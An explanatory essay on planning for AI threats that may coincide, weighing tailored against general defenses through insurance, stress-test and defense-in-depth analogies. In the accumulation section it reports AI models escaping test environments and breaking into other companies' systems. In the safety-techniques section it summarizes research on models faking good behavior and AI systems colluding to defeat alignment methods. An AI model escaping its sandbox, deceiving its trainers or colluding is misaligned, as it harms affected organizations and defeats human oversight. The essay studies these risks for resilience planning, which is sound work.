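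Fréchet's bounds allow j to be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If the threats never coincide, choosing the general defense leaves the planner 0.05 worse off than choosing the tailored one. If they always coincide, choosing the tailored defense leaves the planner 0.15 worse off. A planner who wanted to limit the largest possible mistake would therefore buy the general defense. But few people expect AI threats to coincide every time. If j is between 1% and 3.25%, the largest possible mistake is 0.03 with the general defense and 0.015 with the tailored one, provided the tailored defense keeps working.

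### How the costs affect the choice

The threshold depends heavily on how well the general defense works. It falls to about 1.7% if the general defense cuts the cost of a joint event to 3, and rises to 5% if it cuts the cost only to 5. If the cost remains 6 or more, the tailored defense is always better. If two events together cost only 2, the sum of their separate costs, joint events could be ignored when minimizing expected losses.

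The example also understates the value of general defenses, because it assumes they are useless when only one threat occurs. Extra hospital beds help in an epidemic whether or not there is a cyberattack. If the general defense also cut the loss from a single event by 20%, its expected loss would be 0.184 if the threats were independent, below the tailored defense's 0.19. If it cut that loss by 25% or more, it would be the better choice no matter how rarely the threats coincided. A planner may therefore learn more from how general measures perform in ordinary emergencies than from trying to estimate j.

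The planner might also divide the money between both defenses. If half the money buys half of each benefit, this is a poor idea, because with the common driver the expected loss would be 0.30, higher than with either defense alone. But spending on a defense often has diminishing returns. If half the money buys 70% of each benefit, the expected loss is 0.19 with independent threats and 0.245 with the common driver. The split is then as good as the tailored defense in the first case and better than either defense alone in the second, so the planner hardly needs to know j.

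### Stress tests and disaster scenarios

Financial regulators faced a similar problem after 2008, when they had to decide whether banks could survive another crisis whose probability was unknown. One solution was the stress test, which calculates losses in a specified bad scenario. In 2009, the Federal Reserve asked what would happen to the 19 largest US bank holding companies if output, employment and house prices all fell more than expected. It concluded that ten needed about $75 billion in additional capital in total.

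Lloyd's of London similarly requires its firms to estimate what they would owe under a set of "realistic disaster scenarios", including one in which two hurricanes strike the US East Coast.

In the budget example, a stress test would assume that both A and B occur. The loss would be 10 with the tailored defense and 4 with the general one. The test would show a weakness that a planner could miss by looking only at expected losses, but the general defense would do better on it even if joint events almost never happened. A planner should therefore use the test to find out what would fail in a joint event, then use the threshold to decide how much to spend on fixing it.

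Stress tests also depend on choosing the right scenario. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market, kept passing their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The regulator had not updated the test's model as mortgages became riskier. Similarly, an article in Time argues that defenses against AI-enabled weapons focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist".

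*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises RAND ran on a scenario in which advanced AI makes biological threats worse. Based on the results, it lists capabilities the US government should develop, such as better disease surveillance and early warning. A joint exercise could add a cyberattack in the same week and check whether the response plans for the two events rely on the same officials, laboratories or communications.

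### Limits on accumulation

An insurer limits its accumulation by selling fewer policies that the same event could trigger. For AI, the equivalent is to limit how many important services depend on the same model, data center or contractor. These shared dependencies can be hard to see. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had reached the internet from a test and broken into other organizations' systems, and Meta also reported possible rogue behavior. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), all three companies had worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake.

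*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) proposes measures to limit how far a failure spreads. A company could limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a malfunctioning agent can't place thousands before anyone notices. Data centers could develop ways to shut off one customer's AI system without cutting off everyone else's. Power companies and other infrastructure operators could keep the ability to run their systems without AI, even though this costs money and is less efficient.

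These measures work without an estimate of how often failures will occur, and they can reduce the size of a failure and the chance that it spreads. But Jackson describes a weakest-link problem. After September 11, researchers worried that companies would not pay for protection if less careful companies could still pass damage on to them. AI failures could spread through business networks in the same way, so a company may need its suppliers and customers to take precautions too.

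### Reserves that work against any threat

An insurer can use the same capital to pay for a hurricane, an earthquake or a lawsuit, so it doesn't need a separate fund for each. Governments can likewise keep some money, staff and supplies uncommitted to any one threat. In the two-threat example, a single response team could handle all the events in 99% of years if the threats are independent, but in 96.75% of years if they share the common driver. The common driver would therefore make the team face two crises at once more than three times as often.

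A shared reserve saves money for the same reason pooling does, and it has the same weakness. If it is only large enough for one event, it will run short when two coincide. Small Wars Journal points out that American regions usually help one another after natural disasters, but an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once, leaving little help to spare. It recommends local stockpiles and training so that communities can manage for a while without outside aid.

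Governments also have to replace what they use from their reserves. The US government handed out most of the N95 masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had replaced few of them when COVID-19 arrived. A reserve that can be used against any threat is easy to neglect, because no agency responsible for a particular threat has to maintain it.

### When the protection shares the danger

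Banks that bought protection from AIG learned that a protector can run into trouble at the same time as the thing it protects. Defenders against AI threats increasingly rely on AI, so they should check whether their defenses could fail at the same time as the systems they protect.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is one example. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The companies will mostly contribute credits for using their models, along with access to advanced models and technical support. The lab plans to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks.

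But a cyberattack on data centers, or an emergency order to shut down a dangerous model, could cut the lab off from its main tools during an epidemic. Having several suppliers helps, and the lab will also work with Google DeepMind and the biology company Basecamp Research. It could reduce the risk further by keeping some models on its own computers and testing whether its most urgent work could continue with those alone.

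Military planners use a rule for backups called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), which gives soldiers four ways to communicate, so they can turn to the next when one fails. Small Wars Journal suggests the same approach for critical parts of the economy. It helps only if the four methods depend on different things, since four internet services that rely on one power station would all fail if the station did.

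### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

AI developers rely on the same principle when they combine several methods for making a model safe, an approach called defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together, the same as with only one technique.

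A small amount of dependence is enough to remove most of the benefit. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding an eleventh technique would not usefully reduce that chance if the same condition defeated it too.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions are that the technique costs so much that developers won't use it, AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly, models learn early in training to fake good behavior, AI systems collude, training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general, checking work is not much easier than doing it, and good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

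| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
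| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into current methods, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent defenses would give it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only condition that clearly threatens both is that good behavior in training may not carry over to new situations.

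The counts are a rough guide. Dung and Mai judged each case by reasoning from earlier research rather than by experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, or how likely a technique is to fail when the condition is present. They also classify iterated amplification as safe from faked good behavior and collusion, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Counting both would give it four weaknesses instead of two.

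A second technique can't make up for the safety cost in the way it can for the other conditions. A company that decides Scientist AI is too expensive won't have that layer. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, could develop such techniques.

Their advice on research priorities follows from how often defenses fail together. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time, and a funder can add one of two backups. The first fails 5% of the time, and only when the existing technique also fails. The second fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing technique. Both layers would fail in 5% of cases with the first backup and in 2% with the second, so the second is the better purchase even though it fails four times as often on its own.

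Experiments show that independently written programs can share failures. In a 1986 study, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five AI coding agents, using 23 models, produce 48 versions of the program. These also had many failures in common. If AI systems write, review and test the same software, a flaw may therefore get past all three stages. Using a different model at each stage may help, but a human reviewer or a mathematical proof of correctness would be more likely to catch the flaws that AI systems miss.

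### Where the comparison with insurance fails

An insurer can change its share of a hurricane's cost but not the chance that the hurricane strikes. A planner can change the probabilities and may be able to act on the common driver. In the budget example, cutting the driver's probability from 10% to 5% of years would reduce the expected loss from 0.46 to 0.29, a slightly smaller reduction than either defense achieves if it works as intended. Cutting it to 4% would reduce the loss to about 0.26, a larger reduction than either defense achieves, and removing the driver would reduce it to 0.12. Finance offers few methods for choosing between preventing a common cause and preparing for its effects, since investors usually take recessions as given.

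Unlike storms, attackers also respond to defenses. Suppose half of the attacks prevented by the tailored defense become type B attacks instead, raising the probability of B from 10% to 12.5%. Even if the threats are independent, the expected loss is then 0.225 instead of 0.19, slightly worse than with the general defense.

The best use of a budget can therefore depend on how attackers react. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. In the model, detection deflects attackers in a way that increases extreme losses. Once attackers are capable enough, this defender should spend the whole budget on prevention. Stronger deflection lowers that threshold. A real defender should be wary of cutting detection to zero, since detecting attacks often shows people what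 to prevent.

Attacks on several targets at once can also be easier to notice. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that AI will encourage attackers to strike several parts of an organization's systems in one campaign. Each part leaves traces, and a defender who connects them has a better chance of detecting the whole campaign. The benefit is small if there are few linked traces or the defender is poor at linking them. Dependence between attacks thus gives the defender information, whereas dependence between insured losses usually only makes the insurer's bad years worse.

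The capacity to respond to attacks may itself discourage attackers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to biological threats. If the general defense deterred one in seven attacks of each kind and the threats were independent, its expected loss would fall from 0.22 to about 0.186, which is lower than the expected loss with the tailored defense. But deterrence can't prevent accidents, and it may not work on people who want to cause disruption whatever the response.

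Planners also lack market prices to guide them. Banks before 2008 could at least see the prices of bonds and default swaps, although they often drew the wrong conclusions from them. There is no market price for insuring a country against a joint cyber and biological attack, and there are no past losses from which to calculate one. Planners have to rely on experts, who can more easily judge whether a risk exceeds a threshold than estimate its precise probability.

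As the previous section noted, governments might prevent a second event by restricting AI after the first. Suppose the same fully effective restrictions followed the first event in the budget example with the common driver. With a six-month delay, the expected losses would be almost equal, at 0.243 with the tailored defense and 0.241 with the general one. With a one-month delay, they would be 0.157 and 0.183, so the tailored defense would be better again. A government that can restrict AI quickly and effectively therefore has less need to prepare for joint events.

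### What planners and funders are doing

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides resilience measures into those aimed at particular threats and those that help against several. DNA companies, for example, can check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and computer networks can isolate infected machines. Emergency response plans, public education and human control over critical systems could help with many threats. The report notes that weakness in one area can undermine recovery in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

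The report defines defense in depth as several layers of "independent safeguards". Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that planners have to check whether safeguards are independent rather than assume they are. The report also finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI threats.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) comes closer to explaining how the danger could build up. It treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three. If each rises by 50%, the risk becomes almost 3.4 times as large. The report recommends layers of defense that reduce each factor, and policies that would be useful in a range of possible futures. It supports resilience, but not as an excuse for failing to prevent avoidable risks.

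Many government plans are still organized by type of disaster. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that Australia gives each hazard its own plan and lead agency, and that AI incidents don't fit neatly into any of them. For instance, an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon isn't a cyber incident under the usual definition, because nobody has broken into a computer. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends that the US government build broader abilities to spot emerging AI risks, adapt policy quickly and respond to incidents.

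Spending on these defenses is growing, but it is small compared with spending on AI itself. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research for every $400 spent on advancing AI capabilities, and that almost none of it goes to work on AI and cybersecurity together. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society from AI risks. In October 2026, the British government announced a much larger package of £600 million for biosecurity, cyber defenses and research (Dunya News, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026).

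The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has made the largest funding promise. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it is completing more than $130 million in resilience grants and plans to spend $25 billion in the coming years. The $25 billion covers medical research as well as defenses. The resilience program's four areas are biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

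Zaremba favors biological defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These do nothing about a cyberattack, so in the budget example they would count as tailored to one threat. They could still be an excellent purchase, since they work whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and nobody has to guess the pathogen in advance.

Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues more broadly for "threat-agnostic" measures, which help against several AI risks and other disasters. The charity argues that most funders have concentrated on preventing the release of dangerous AI, which leaves better opportunities in preparing for its aftermath. It gave CNAS $156,770 to study how the US government could detect and respond to advanced AI threats. Neither Zaremba nor Founders Pledge estimates how often different threats would coincide,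 but the case for general measures doesn't depend on that frequency if such measures also help in a single disaster.

The case for general defenses depends on whether they work under pressure. With the common driver, the general defense in the budget example has to succeed in more than 92% of joint events to beat a tailored defense that works as intended. A funder could test this by paying for drills in which hospitals, power companies and emergency services handle two crises on the same day.
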